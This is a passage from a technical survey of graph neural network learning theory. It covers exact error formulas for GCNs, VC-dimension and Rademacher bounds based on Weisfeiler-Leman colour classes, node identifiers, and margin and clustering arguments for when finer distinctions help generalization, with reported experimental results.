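Shi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trained networks. On Cora, the test loss of a one-layer GCN peaked clearly, with a matching dip in accuracy. A two-layer GCN with ReLU kept the peak in the loss, but its accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of labels. When they replaced 30 percent of the links and randomized 30 percent of the feature entries, double descent in the loss appeared even with strong regularization. On Texas, a heterophilic graph of 183 web pages with 1,703 features each, the accuracy of the one-layer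 network fell almost steadily as labels were added, which also agrees with the theory. In the linear model, the peak for Cora would be at 1,433 labels, which is about half of all documents and far more than the 140 labels in the standard split.

The formulas rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. They also assume a conjecture that replacing the adjacency matrix with a matrix of Gaussian random numbers of the same mean and variance does not change the losses. In simulations with 5,000 nodes and an average degree of 30, the measured losses agreed with the formulas.

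### Self-links in heterophilic graphs

For the network $AXw$, the loss depends on $\lambda^2$, so a heterophilic graph ($\lambda<0$) is as useful as an equally strong homophilic one. Self-links break this symmetry by replacing $A$ with $A+cI$, where $c=1$ in a standard GCN. In a heterophilic graph, the neighbours' average points towards the opposite class, so adding the node's own features cancels part of the signal and subtracting them strengthens it. Shi and colleagues confirmed in the model that a negative $c$ lowers the test loss for heterophilic graphs.

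They then tried negative self-links on two heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages, in a two-layer GCN and in FSGNN, one of the most accurate models on these data at the time.

| Dataset | GCN, no self-links | GCN, negative self-links | FSGNN | FSGNN, negative self-links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 75.8% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Squirrel | 67.2% | 68.6% | 74.1% | 74.3% |

Accuracy rose in all four comparisons, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation of 1 to 2 points across data splits. The experiment is better evidence that the effect has the predicted sign than that it matters in practice.

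### Distance from the optimal error

Because the model specifies how the data arise, one can calculate the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest error that any method could achieve. *Asymptotic generalization error of a single-layer graph convolutional network* (Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2024) compared it with the error of the one-layer network. The paper extended the analysis of Shi and colleagues from least squares to any convex loss, again with the replica method, and used directed edges to simplify the calculation.

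The squared, logistic and hinge losses gave almost the same accuracy at their best settings. In this model the best regularization is very strong. It keeps the outputs close to zero, where the three losses are nearly identical. Without self-links, and with a share $\rho$ of the nodes labelled, the accuracy under strong regularization is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda^2(1+\mu)}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha)/\rho+\lambda^2(1+\mu)(1+\alpha+\mu)}}\right),$$

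where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\lambda=1.5$, $\mu=3$ and $\alpha=4$, it is 79 percent with a tenth of the nodes labelled and 84 percent with half of them.

As the graph becomes more informative, the error falls roughly as $e^{-\tau\lambda^2}$ with

$$\tau=\frac{1+\mu}{2(1+\alpha+\mu)},$$

while the optimal error falls as $e^{-\lambda^2}$. The rate $\tau$ is always below 1/2. In the example it is 1/4, so the network needs a $\lambda$ twice as large to match the optimal exponent. More labels do not help, since $\tau$ does not depend on $\rho$. Better features do, although the optimal method reaches its rate from the graph alone. Duranthon and Zdeborová conclude that the network makes poor use of both the graph and the features.

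Tuning the self-links improves accuracy but leaves the rate unchanged. The best self-link strength is close to $c=1/\lambda$, which is negative for heterophilic graphs, in agreement with Shi and colleagues. This rule also held when the features came from photographs of clothing, though the graph in that test was still synthetic.

Much of the shortfall comes from looking only one step away. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, analysed networks with $K$ rounds of diffusion and a single trained layer,

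$$h^{(j+1)}=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\tilde A+c_jI\Big)h^{(j)},$$

where $\tilde A$ is a rescaled adjacency matrix and $c_j$ the strength of a residual connection. Two rounds are enough to reach the optimal rate. At moderate $\lambda$, accuracy keeps rising with $K$, but only if the residual connections grow in proportion to $K$. If they are too weak, oversmoothing sets in.

As the number of rounds goes to infinity, the diffusion becomes continuous and the features become $e^{t\tilde A/\sqrt n}X$ for some constant $t$. Expanding the exponential gives nodes $j$ steps away a weight proportional to $t^j/j!$. Distant nodes still contribute, but their weight eventually shrinks too fast for them to outweigh the near ones. If the network also ignores the direction of the edges, its accuracy is close to optimal for a wide range of parameters. In this model, depth is therefore useful, and the harm practitioners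 see in deep networks comes from how the layers combine their inputs.

These exact results all concern networks without hidden nonlinearities, on data in which the graph and the features reflect the same two classes. In real data, the graph may group nodes differently from the features. Ayday and colleagues report deriving the exact error of linear GCNs for this case too, and find that such misalignment and heterophily both cause particular architectures to fail. They list the error of a trained nonlinear GNN on a sparse graph from the block model as an open problem. The kernel limits do not yet solve it, because existing proofs let either the width or the graph grow while the other stays fixed.

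## Counting distinguishable graphs as a measure of capacity, 2023–2025

Unlike the exact error formulas, counting arguments allow hidden nonlinearities and do not assume that the data come from a known random model. In *WL meet VC*, Morris and colleagues used a counting argument to connect the theories of generalization and expressive power. They proved that, for graphs of bounded size, the VC dimension of sufficiently wide MPNNs equals the number of graphs that colour refinement can separate. The paper also gives the first lower bounds on the VC dimension of GNNs.

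### One label per class

Take all graphs with at most $n$ nodes in which every node has $q$ features, each equal to 0 or 1. There are finitely many of them, and $L$ rounds of colour refinement divide them into 1-WL classes, which are sets of graphs that the algorithm cannot tell apart. If $M$ is the number of classes, MPNNs with $L$ layers and unlimited width satisfy

$$\mathrm{VCdim}=M.$$

The VC dimension cannot exceed $M$, because any $M+1$ graphs include two from the same class, and no shattered set can contain both. This upper bound holds for every width and every choice of AGG, UPD and READOUT.

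For the other half, pick one graph from each class. The construction from *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* gives $L$ layers in which nodes of different colours have different vectors, across all $M$ graphs at once. A sum over the nodes then counts the colours, and further weights turn the counts into a single whole number $z$ that differs from graph to graph. Let $c_i$ be this number for the $i$-th graph, and let $s(x)$ be the function that equals $x$ between 0 and 1, 0 below and 1 above. The readout computes

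$$a_i=s(z-c_i+1),\qquad b_i=s(c_i-z+1),\qquad g_i=s(a_i+b_i-1).$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if $z\ge c_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is 1 if $z\le c_i$ and 0 otherwise, so $g_i$ is 1 only for the $i$-th graph. A last layer with weights $y_1,\dots,y_M$ outputs $\sum_j y_jg_j$, which is $y_i$ on the $i$-th graph. Changing these weights produces all $2^M$ labellings.

The count is useful only if the features are discrete, because with real-valued features even single-node graphs fall into infinitely many classes.

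There are 52 graphs without features on at most five nodes. Colour refinement separates all of them, so the VC dimension is 52. According to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of simple graphs on n unlabeled nodes*, there are 156 graphs on six nodes and 12,005,168 on ten. Colour refinement separates most of the graphs on ten nodes, so the VC dimension for graphs of that size is in the millions.

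With a VC dimension this large, the standard VC bound falls below 1 only when the sample contains more than five times as many graphs as there are classes. If all classes were equally likely, such a sample would miss only about one class in 200, so a learner that memorized one label per class would also do well.

The equality also describes networks much larger than those trained in practice. The construction uses layers up to $2nM$ units wide, which is 520 for graphs with at most five nodes and over 100 million for graphs with at most ten.

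### Graphs of unbounded size

The number of classes increases without limit as $n$ grows, so wide MPNNs have infinite VC dimension on graphs of arbitrary size. Morris and colleagues showed that two layers of width two are enough to make the VC dimension infinite. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (Daniëls and Geerts, 2024) reduced this to one layer of width one, with a simpler construction.

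The network has a single adjustable weight $\gamma$. Every node starts with the value 1, and the layer computes $f(\gamma-\deg(v))$, where $f$ is a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at $-2$ and 0 at every other integer. A node contributes 1 to the sum readout if its degree is $\gamma+2$, and nothing otherwise. This network shatters two graphs, the first made up of a 3-leaf star and a 5-leaf star, and the second of a 4-leaf star and a 5-leaf star.

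| Weight γ | Degree that counts | Output, stars with 3 and 5 leaves | Output, stars with 4 and 5 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The $j$-th of the $b$ graphs has one star with $k+2$ leaves for each number $k$ from 0 to $2^b-1$ whose $j$-th binary digit is 1. The network's output on the $j$-th graph is then the $j$-th binary digit of $\gamma$, so the $2^b$ values of $\gamma$ give all the labellings of the $b$ graphs.

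Shattering ten graphs this way requires between 264,000 and 394,000 nodes per graph, and shattering twenty requires more than 270 billion. The weight must also store one bit per graph. A $b$-bit weight has only $2^b$ settings, so this family cannot shatter more than $b$ graphs, and its VC dimension is exactly $b$. Morris and colleagues proved the same for their two-layer networks. At a fixed numerical precision, a network of fixed size therefore has finite VC dimension even if the graphs are arbitrarily large.

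The construction contains a second, constant weight of $-1$. Daniëls and Geerts removed it with an activation function based on the sine. They store the labels $x_1,\dots,x_b$ in the number $\gamma=\sum_k x_k/4^k$ and use the fact that

$$\sin\!\Big(4^j\,\frac{\pi}{2}\,\gamma\Big)\ \ge 0.86\ \text{ if } x_j=1,\qquad \le 0.5\ \text{ if } x_j=0.$$

Multiplying by $4^j$ turns all digits before the $j$-th into whole multiples of $2\pi$, which don't change the sine. For the labels 1, 0, 1, $\gamma$ is 0.265625 and the three sines are 0.995, 0.38 and 1. In a graph, a node with $4^j$ neighbours can produce the factor $4^j$ by adding up that many copies of $\gamma$.

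The result matters because width-one networks are expressive. According to Daniëls and Geerts, Bravo and others proved in 2024 that these networks can simulate colour refinement on graphs of every size if their activations are smooth enough and not polynomials. Narrowing a network to width one does not reduce its expressive power or, on graphs of unbounded size, its VC dimension.

### Colours per graph

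Limiting the number of colours that occur within any one graph also makes the VC dimension finite. If this number is at most $u$, Morris and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with $L$ layers and $P$ parameters have a VC dimension of order

$$L\,P\,\log(uP).$$

The proof counts regions of weight space, as in the older VC bounds. The network always computes the same values for nodes of the same colour, so the proof needs only one node per colour, and $u$ replaces $n$. For example, a regular graph with a million nodes and no features counts as a single node. The logarithm of $u$ is necessary because, in the star construction, the network shatters $b$ graphs with $2^b$ colours each.

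This bound depends much more on the weights than on the graphs. For a network with five layers of width 64, which has 41,345 parameters, doubling the number of colours per graph from 10 to 20 raises the bound by about 5 percent, from 4.1 to 4.3 million, ignoring constants.

The dependence is stronger for sigmoid networks. D'Inverno and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the total number of colours over all rounds of refinement, but only with the logarithm of the number of initial colours. In decalin, the ten carbons have two colours after one round and three after each later round. For three layers the total is 8, compared with 30 if every carbon counted separately in every layer, so the bound shrinks by a factor of about 14. D'Inverno and colleagues also point out that although many colours within each graph raise the VC dimension, many different colourings across the training set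 provide more distinct examples to learn from.

They tested the bound by dividing the NCI1 molecules into four groups according to their number of nodes per colour. This ratio was at most 1.1 in the first group and between 1.4 and 8 in the last. The gap between training and test accuracy changed with the share of colours as they expected. But the groups contain different molecules, with the most symmetric ones all in the last group, so other differences between the molecules could also explain the change.

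### Class counts and measured gaps

Morris and colleagues compared class counts with trained networks on six datasets. They trained ReLU networks of width 64, with zero to six layers, on 90 percent of the graphs for 500 epochs. More layers correspond to more rounds of refinement and so to more classes. The table shows four of the datasets, with accuracies in percent. ENZYMES contains proteins from six enzyme families, and the other three contain molecules.

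| Dataset | Graphs | Layers | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 0 | 2,819 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 1.5 |
| | | 3 | 4,317 | 99.4 | 82.8 | 16.6 |
| | | 6 | 4,317 | 99.1 | 83.5 | 15.6 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 0 | 2,889 | 74.5 | 67.9 | 6.6 |
| | | 3 | 4,039 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 16.3 |
| | | 6 | 4,039 | 99.6 | 83.4 | 16.2 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 1 | 595 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 14.4 |
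| | | 6 | 595 | 99.4 | 54.0 | 45.4 |
| MCF-7 | 27,770 | 0 | 11,533 | 91.7 | 91.9 | −0.2 |
| | | 4 | 27,059 | 92.0 | 92.1 | −0.1 |

On Mutagenicity and NCI1, the gap between training and test accuracy stopped growing at about the depth where the number of classes stopped growing. Morris and colleagues conclude that the results largely confirm the theory. A simpler explanation is that training accuracy reached almost 100 percent at the same depth, after which the gap could grow only if test accuracy fell.

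The other two datasets do not fit the theory. On ENZYMES the gap tripled while the number of classes stayed at 595. On MCF-7 the number of classes more than doubled, but the gap stayed near zero because these networks never fitted the training data closely.

A second experiment varied the width of five-layer networks. On ENZYMES, the gap grew from 6 points at width 4 to 45 points at width 1,024, in line with a bound that grows with the number of parameters. But test accuracy also rose, from 25 to 54 percent, and was higher at width 1,024 than at width 4 on all six datasets.

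The third experiment concerned bit length. Morris and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels on small trees, in which the root has two children and the remaining nodes are leaves below them. For trees with 70 nodes, networks of width 4 did not exceed 75 percent training accuracy, while those of width 64 and 256 fitted nearly all labels. The networks used standard 32-bit numbers, and the researchers varied width as a substitute for precision, since several low-precision weights can together represent one precise weight. Changing the precision itself was less informative, because 64-bit numbers made no clear difference and training with 16-bit numbers was unstable. The experiment therefore supports a link between width and capacity but hardly tests whether bit length affects capacity.

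### A bound from the classes in the sample

The VC dimension counts all classes that could occur, most of which a given dataset never contains. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, count only the classes among the $N$ training graphs. If there are $p$ of them and the network's outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)\le\sqrt{\frac pN}.$$

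To derive this, let $N_j$ be the number of training graphs in class $j$ and $Z_j$ the sum of their random signs. The network has the same output $f_j$ on all of them, so

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_{j=1}^p f_jZ_j\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^p\mathbb E|Z_j|\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^p\sqrt{N_j}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac pN}.$$

The first inequality uses $|f_j|\le1$, the second uses the fact that $Z_j^2$ averages $N_j$, and the last is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

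For 1,000 graphs, the bound is 0.32 with 100 classes and 0.95 with 900. Adding the confidence term of 0.13 guarantees, at 95 percent confidence, that expected error exceeds training error by at most 0.45 with 100 classes. With 900 classes the total exceeds 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. Counting only the number of classes also ignores their sizes. If one of the 100 classes contains 901 graphs and the others contain one each, the bound computed from the sum of the $\sqrt{N_j}$ is 0.13 instead of 0.32.

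Almost every graph in the molecule datasets above is the only member of its class. The 4,039 classes of NCI1 give $\sqrt{4039/4110}=0.99$, and the values for Mutagenicity, ENZYMES and MCF-7 are also 0.99 or more. With zero layers, when the network only counts atom types, the value for NCI1 is still 0.84.

Carrasco and colleagues prove two extensions but report no experiments. First, if the number of graphs in each class $j$ differs by at most $\varepsilon_j$ between two samples of $N$ graphs, the Rademacher complexities differ by at most $\sum_j\varepsilon_j/N$, so exchanging 20 of 1,000 graphs changes the complexity by at most 0.04. Second, the bound holds for any architecture that can distinguish only graphs that some colouring test distinguishes, with that test's classes replacing the 1-WL classes.

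### Does separating more graphs raise the error?

A finer test divides the same sample into at least as many classes, so the bound for a more expressive architecture is at least as large. Carrasco and colleagues take this to confirm the common belief that more expressive networks generalize worse. In *Towards Bridging Generalization and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Geerts and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off as a conjecture of theoretical studies. In their slides, they contrast it with the observation that some powerful GNNs generalize well in practice.

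The counting results do not prove the conjecture, because the generalization gap can be smaller even when its upper bound is larger. Adding functions to a hypothesis class can widen the worst gap in the class but never narrow it. However, training selects only one function, and the larger class may contain a better one.

Under the lower bound that Mohri quotes, a larger VC dimension forces any learner to use more data for at least one distribution, but not necessarily for all of them. Proofs of such bounds typically take a set of graphs that the network can shatter and label them almost at random, so that one graph's label reveals nothing about the others. Chemists, by contrast, expect one molecule's label to help predict those of similar molecules, since similar molecules often have similar properties.

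A small example shows that the more expressive network can have the smaller generalization gap. Suppose half of all graphs are six-node cycles with label 1 and the other half are pairs of triangles with label 0. An MPNN and a network that can distinguish the two types are each trained on ten of these graphs.

| | MPNN | Network that separates the graphs |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension on these graphs | 1 | 2 |
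| Bound $\sqrt{p/N}$ | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Average training error | 0.38 | 0 |
| Average expected error | 0.5 | below 0.001 |
| Average gap | 0.12 | below 0.001 |

The MPNN has to give both graphs the same label and learns the one more common in the sample. That label's advantage in the sample does not carry over to new graphs, which produces the gap. The other network makes errors only if all ten training graphs are the same kind, which has probability 1/512. Both capacity measures rank the two networks in the wrong order.

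A network that distinguishes more graphs can also have the larger generalization gap, as expected. If the labels on a very large collection of graphs are coin tosses, a network that separates all the graphs can memorize the training sample and then has a gap of about one half, while a network that gives every graph the same output has almost no gap. Which case applies depends on how the labels relate to the graphs, and the number of classes does not capture this relationship. Later work accounts for it through margins and finds conditions under which finer distinctions help.

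The class counts are also too similar to explain why a more expressive network would overfit much more than an MPNN on data such as NCI1. Morris and colleagues extended their theorem to $k$-GNNs, whose VC dimension equals the number of $k$-WL classes. Since colour refinement already separates most graphs on ten nodes, even a network that separates all of them has less than twice the VC dimension of an MPNN on these graphs, and the ratio tends to 1 as graphs get larger. On NCI1, a perfect isomorphism test could raise the number of classes from 4,039 to at most 4,110, and the bound of Carrasco and colleagues from 0.99 to 1.

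### The cost of node identifiers

Node identifiers can multiply the number of 1-WL classes. *On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks* (Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the VC dimension of a sufficiently expressive MPNN with identifiers is the number of 1-WL classes among all graphs *after* their nodes receive identifiers. If the numbering is arbitrary, a graph with $n$ nodes and no symmetries becomes $n!$ different numbered graphs. The 12 million graphs on ten nodes become $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, numbered graphs. Random identifiers from a large set of values produce even more.

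The increase in VC dimension can be avoided if the numbering depends only on the graph. Tinhofer's algorithm runs colour refinement, gives a new colour to one of the nodes that still share a colour, and repeats these steps until every node has a different colour. It then numbers the nodes by colour. In formaldehyde, only the two hydrogens share a colour, and the numbered molecule is the same whichever one the algorithm picks, whereas arbitrary numbering produces 12 versions. Pellizzoni and colleagues proved that Tinhofer's numbering does not raise the VC dimension on graphs that colour refinement identifies.

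Experiments on regular graphs tested the prediction by training networks on several renumbered copies of each graph. With random or arbitrary identifiers, networks needed many copies before they recognized new ones, and larger graphs required more copies. With Tinhofer's numbering, a single copy was enough on one family of ring-shaped graphs. Drawing new random identifiers in every epoch would remove the need for extra copies if training covered all numberings, but there are far too many to cover.

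The count also led to a better architecture for finding small patterns. The network extracts each node's neighbourhood, numbers the nodes within it instead of across the whole graph, applies one message-passing layer and outputs whether any neighbourhood contains the pattern. There are far fewer possible neighbourhoods than graphs, so the VC dimension is lower. The task in the table is to detect four-node cycles in 1,000 graphs whose nodes all have degree three.

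| Network | Identifiers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | none | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| | arbitrary | 100% | 60.6% |
| | Tinhofer | 100% | 61.4% |
| Neighbourhoods | none | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| | arbitrary | 99.6% | 93.2% |
| | Tinhofer | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The network that runs on whole graphs cannot tell any of these graphs apart unless it is given identifiers. Identifiers let it memorize every graph, but it then learns little that carries over to new graphs. The network that runs on neighbourhoods can express the right answer and far fewer wrong ones.

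The count predicts the gap less well on real molecules. Two-layer networks on NCI1 had a gap of 18 points without identifiers, 33 with arbitrary numbering and 27 with Tinhofer's. Colour refinement identifies nearly all of these molecules, so Tinhofer's numbering should barely have widened the gap. Pellizzoni and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the numbering's sensitivity to small changes. Replacing one atom can change its place in the order and so renumber many others, which gives the network very different inputs for two similar molecules.

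They therefore designed a weaker scheme that numbers only nodes that share a colour, and only within their group. Most atoms keep their original features, and the gap on NCI1 returned to 18 points, although both schemes produce about the same number of classes on these molecules. Pellizzoni and colleagues explain the difference using covering numbers, which depend on the distances between graphs. On COLLAB-b, a two-class version of the collaboration networks, the weaker scheme widened the gap from 0 to 12 points and raised test accuracy from 75.3 to 80.8 percent.

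## When finer distinctions improve generalization, 2024–2026

MPNNs with added subgraph counts often reach higher test accuracy than plain MPNNs trained on the same data. Worst-case theory does not predict this improvement, because an architecture that separates more graphs than colour refinement has a VC dimension at least as large as an MPNN's. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) seeks an explanation in the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest graph vectors. Two graphs may get different vectors that are still too close together, or too badly placed, for a simple boundary to put them on the correct sides.

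### Partial concepts

The VC dimension takes into account every labelling a class can produce, including those it produces only with a very small margin. A theory that Noga Alon and others published in 2021 leaves these out. A *partial concept* is a function that gives some inputs the label 0 or 1 and is undefined on the rest. To shatter a set, a class of partial concepts must produce each labelling with a function defined on the whole set. As with ordinary classes, a finite VC dimension is equivalent to learnability.

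Call a labelled set of vectors $(r,\lambda)$-separable if it fits in a ball of radius $r$ and the convex hulls of the two classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart. The number $\lambda$ is the geometric margin, the distance from the best dividing plane to the nearest example. The partial concepts whose labelled points are always $(r,\lambda)$-separable have a VC dimension of order

$$\frac{r^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

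The upper bound has a short proof for planes through the centre of the ball. Suppose the class shatters $m$ vectors $x_i$, measured from the centre. For every choice of signs $\sigma_i$, some unit vector $w$ satisfies $\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge\lambda$ for all $i$, so $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ has length at least $m\lambda$. For random signs, the squared length of this sum averages $\sum_i|x_i|^2\le mr^2$. Hence $m^2\lambda^2\le mr^2$, so $m\le r^2/\lambda^2$. Perpendicular vectors of length $r$ attain this bound.

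Ordinary linear classifiers on vectors with $d$ entries have VC dimension $d+1$, which grows when a finer test produces more colours, but the margin bound does not contain $d$. Franks and colleagues apply this bound to a graph's colour counts, the vector of how many nodes have each colour in each of $T+1$ rounds, including the initial one. With these vectors rescaled to length 1, the VC dimension is of order $1/\lambda^2$, as long as the graphs have at least about that many nodes. For the lower bound, they use regular graphs of different degrees, which share no colours after the first round, so their count vectors for those rounds are perpendicular.

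The same orders hold when the initial colours also record subgraphs. They also hold for wide MPNNs that compute these vectors and then classify linearly. The upper bound does not extend to MPNNs in general, because a nonlinear network can fit labels that no linear classifier can.

### One set of graphs, two sets of labels

An example adapted from a construction by Franks and colleagues shows how subgraph information changes the margin. Four graphs each contain a six-node cycle or two triangles, plus some isolated nodes. One round of colour refinement counts the isolated nodes and the nodes with two neighbours. Marking the nodes that lie in triangles splits the count of nodes with two neighbours into those in triangles and those in the six-node cycle.

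| Graph | Counts without marks | Counts with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles, 1 isolated node | (6, 1) | (6, 0, 1) |
| Six-node cycle, 2 isolated nodes | (6, 2) | (0, 6, 2) |
| Two triangles, 3 isolated nodes | (6, 3) | (6, 0, 3) |
| Six-node cycle, 4 isolated nodes | (6, 4) | (0, 6, 4) |

Suppose first that each graph is labelled by whether it contains triangles. Without marks, the four vectors lie on a line with alternating labels, so no plane separates the classes, even though colour refinement distinguishes all four graphs. Adding marks makes the classes separable, with a margin of 4.24 in a ball of radius 4.5.

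If the label indicates whether the graph has at least three isolated nodes, the marks are irrelevant to it and worsen generalization.

| Label depends on | $r^2/\lambda^2$ without marks | $r^2/\lambda^2$ with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | not separable | 1.1 |
| Isolated nodes | 9 | 20.5 |

In the second row, the margin grows from 0.5 to 0.99, but the radius triples because the marks push graphs with the same label far apart. The extra distinctions are the same in both rows, and only their relation to the labels differs.

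### When the margin grows

Franks and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. If all graphs have the same number of nodes, and some pattern from a given list occurs in every graph of one class but in none of the other, then marking the patterns makes the classes linearly separable.

For two connected $n$-node graphs, only one of which contains the pattern, they argue that colour refinement spreads the marks until the graphs share no colour. The count vectors are then perpendicular and at least $\sqrt{2n}$ apart. Marking the pattern therefore cannot reduce the margin if it was previously below half this distance, $\sqrt{n/2}$. The theorem gives the threshold as $\sqrt{2n}$, overlooking that the margin is half the distance.

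Marks can also reduce the distance between two graphs. For example, suppose one graph consists of ten isolated nodes, a triangle and a seven-node cycle, and the other consists of ten isolated nodes and two groups of five nodes with every possible edge between the groups. Over the initial round and one further round, their count vectors are $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$ apart. Triangle marks reduce this distance to $\sqrt{176}\approx13.3$, because they split the first graph's ten cycle nodes into seven and three, which contribute $7^2+3^2=58$ to the squared distance in the second of these rounds instead of $10^2=100$. Franks and colleagues use a complete graph on ten nodes instead of the two groups. Every node in a complete graph of that size is in a triangle, and the marks increase the distance over the same rounds to 16.

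Marks never bring two graphs closer under the Weisfeiler-Leman optimal assignment kernel. This kernel takes the smaller of the two graphs' node counts for each colour in each round, and adds these up to measure similarity. Marks split colours, which never raises this sum. In the last example, marks increase the distance from 4.5 to 5.1.

Larger distances alone do not guarantee a larger margin, because graphs of the same class may also move apart. Franks and colleagues prove that the margin grows if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs of different classes exceeds the largest increase between graphs of the same class. This condition is strict, since a single pair of graphs can violate it.

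### Does training find a large margin?

These results show that weights with a large margin exist. To show that training finds them, Franks and colleagues studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps, for MPNNs without activation functions. With sum aggregation, self-links and a sum readout, the output of such a network is

$$\mathbf{1}^\top(A+I)^LX\;W^{(1)}\cdots W^{(L)},$$

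where $A$ is the adjacency matrix. This is a linear function of the vector $\mathbf{1}^\top(A+I)^LX$. Suppose that some linear function classifies all training graphs correctly, that the loss is exponential, and that the graphs closest to the best boundary have vectors that span the whole space. The product of the weight matrices then converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin.

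The theorem extends to networks with pattern marks, but not to ReLU networks. It is also of little use for graphs without node features, because the vector then reduces to a single positive number and the network, which has no bias term, gives every graph the same label.

### Margins in experiments

Franks and colleagues first tested graphs built like the four above, with 16 to 128 nodes. Without pattern marks, a linear classifier on the colour counts scored about 47 percent on test graphs and an MPNN scored about 48 percent. Both scored 100 percent with marks. The assignment kernel without marks scored 37 percent, probably because the training graphs most similar to a test graph have one isolated node more or fewer and the opposite label.

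A second experiment used 1,000 random graphs with 20 nodes each. Each graph's label was its number of four-node cycles, and the marks showed which nodes lie in such a cycle. The table gives the percent accuracy of linear classifiers.

| Edge probability | Train / test, no marks | Train / test, marks | Margin with marks | Gap with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1 / 92.3 | 100 / 99.9 | 0.037 | 0.1 |
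| 0.1 | 89.7 / 46.8 | 100 / 98.2 | 0.009 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 48.7 / 5.4 | 100 / 78.9 | 0.002 | 21.1 |
| 0.3 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 100 / 7.3 | 0.002 | 92.7 |

The unmarked counts were never linearly separable, and marks raised test accuracy at every density. Among the marked versions, those with smaller margins had larger gaps, as the theory predicts. But the last two rows have the same margin to three decimals and very different gaps. Denser graphs also contain more cycles, which produces more classes with fewer examples each and would widen the gap regardless of the margin. In the densest graphs, the gap is twice as large with marks as without them.

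The bound is also far too large to predict these gaps. For vectors of length 1, a margin of 0.037 gives $1/\lambda^2\approx730$. With about 900 training graphs and this VC dimension, the standard bound exceeds 1, while the measured gap is 0.1 points.

On real protein data, the margin explains only some of the results. Franks and colleagues removed the node features to isolate the effect of structure. On PROTEINS, marking cycles of three to six nodes reduced the margin from 0.090 to 0.050 and widened the generalization gap from 12 to 27 points. On ENZYMES, marking cycles of three and four nodes reduced the margin slightly, from 0.023 to 0.020, yet test accuracy rose from 34.1 to 40.6 percent.

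### Clusters within classes

Li and colleagues consider how all the graphs in each class are spread out, whereas a margin depends on the few graphs nearest the boundary. They build on a bound for general classifiers by Ching-Yao Chuang and others. That bound uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance one has to move the points of one sample to turn it into another.

Let $\chi(G)$ be the colour histogram of a graph, meaning its vector of colour counts. Graphs with equal histograms get equal vectors from an MPNN, so some function $g$ turns histograms into the network's graph vectors. Let $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ be its Lipschitz constant. For a margin threshold $\gamma$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

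$$R(f)-\hat R_\gamma(f)\le\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\frac{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_c)\,\mathrm{Lip}(g)}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\,W_1\big(\chi(T_c),\chi(T_c')\big)\Big]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The outer average is over the classes $c$, and $\rho_c$ gives the margin as a function of the graph vector. $T_c$ and $T_c'$ are two independent samples from class $c$, each with as many graphs as the training set has from that class. The Wasserstein term is zero if all graphs in a class have the same histogram, but scattered histograms make the two samples differ, which increases the bound. The term shrinks only as $m^{-1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of graphs and $d$ is the number of histogram entries, so with ten colours, halving it may take about 1,000 times as many graphs.

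Any test at least as fine as the network can supply the histograms. A finer test often increases the scatter within classes, but it can also reduce $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$. If the network's vectors are at most $B$ apart and different histograms are at least $S$ apart, then $\mathrm{Lip}(g)\le B/S$. Finer colours can increase $S$, which lowers this bound.

The proven bound depends on the distance between classes only through the margin $\gamma$, which cannot be large when classes lie close together. Li and colleagues substitute this limit on $\gamma$ into the bound and present the result as a second theorem. The step does not hold as printed, because it replaces $1/\gamma$ with a smaller number in an upper bound.

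Four graphs from PROTEINS, two from each class, illustrate both effects. The finer versions add homomorphism counts, which count the ways to map a pattern into the graph so that each edge of the pattern maps to an edge of the graph.

| Node information | Distance within one class | Distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour refinement only | 4.796 | 4.582 | 1.05 |
| With 4-cycle counts | 4.123 | 4.511 | 0.91 |
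| With 4-clique counts | 5.000 | 4.840 | 1.03 |

Counting 4-cycles brings the two graphs of one class closer together, while counting 4-cliques moves them farther apart. Li and colleagues present counting 4-cliques as a case where more expressive power hurts, but it is slightly better than using no counts once the distance between classes is taken into account.

### Does the clustering bound track the gap?

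Li and colleagues trained MPNNs with one to six layers and estimated the bound by sampling from the training data. The table compares the shallowest and deepest networks and gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap, 1 layer | Accuracy gap, 6 layers | Bound, 1 layer | Bound, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 25.4 | 28.9 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
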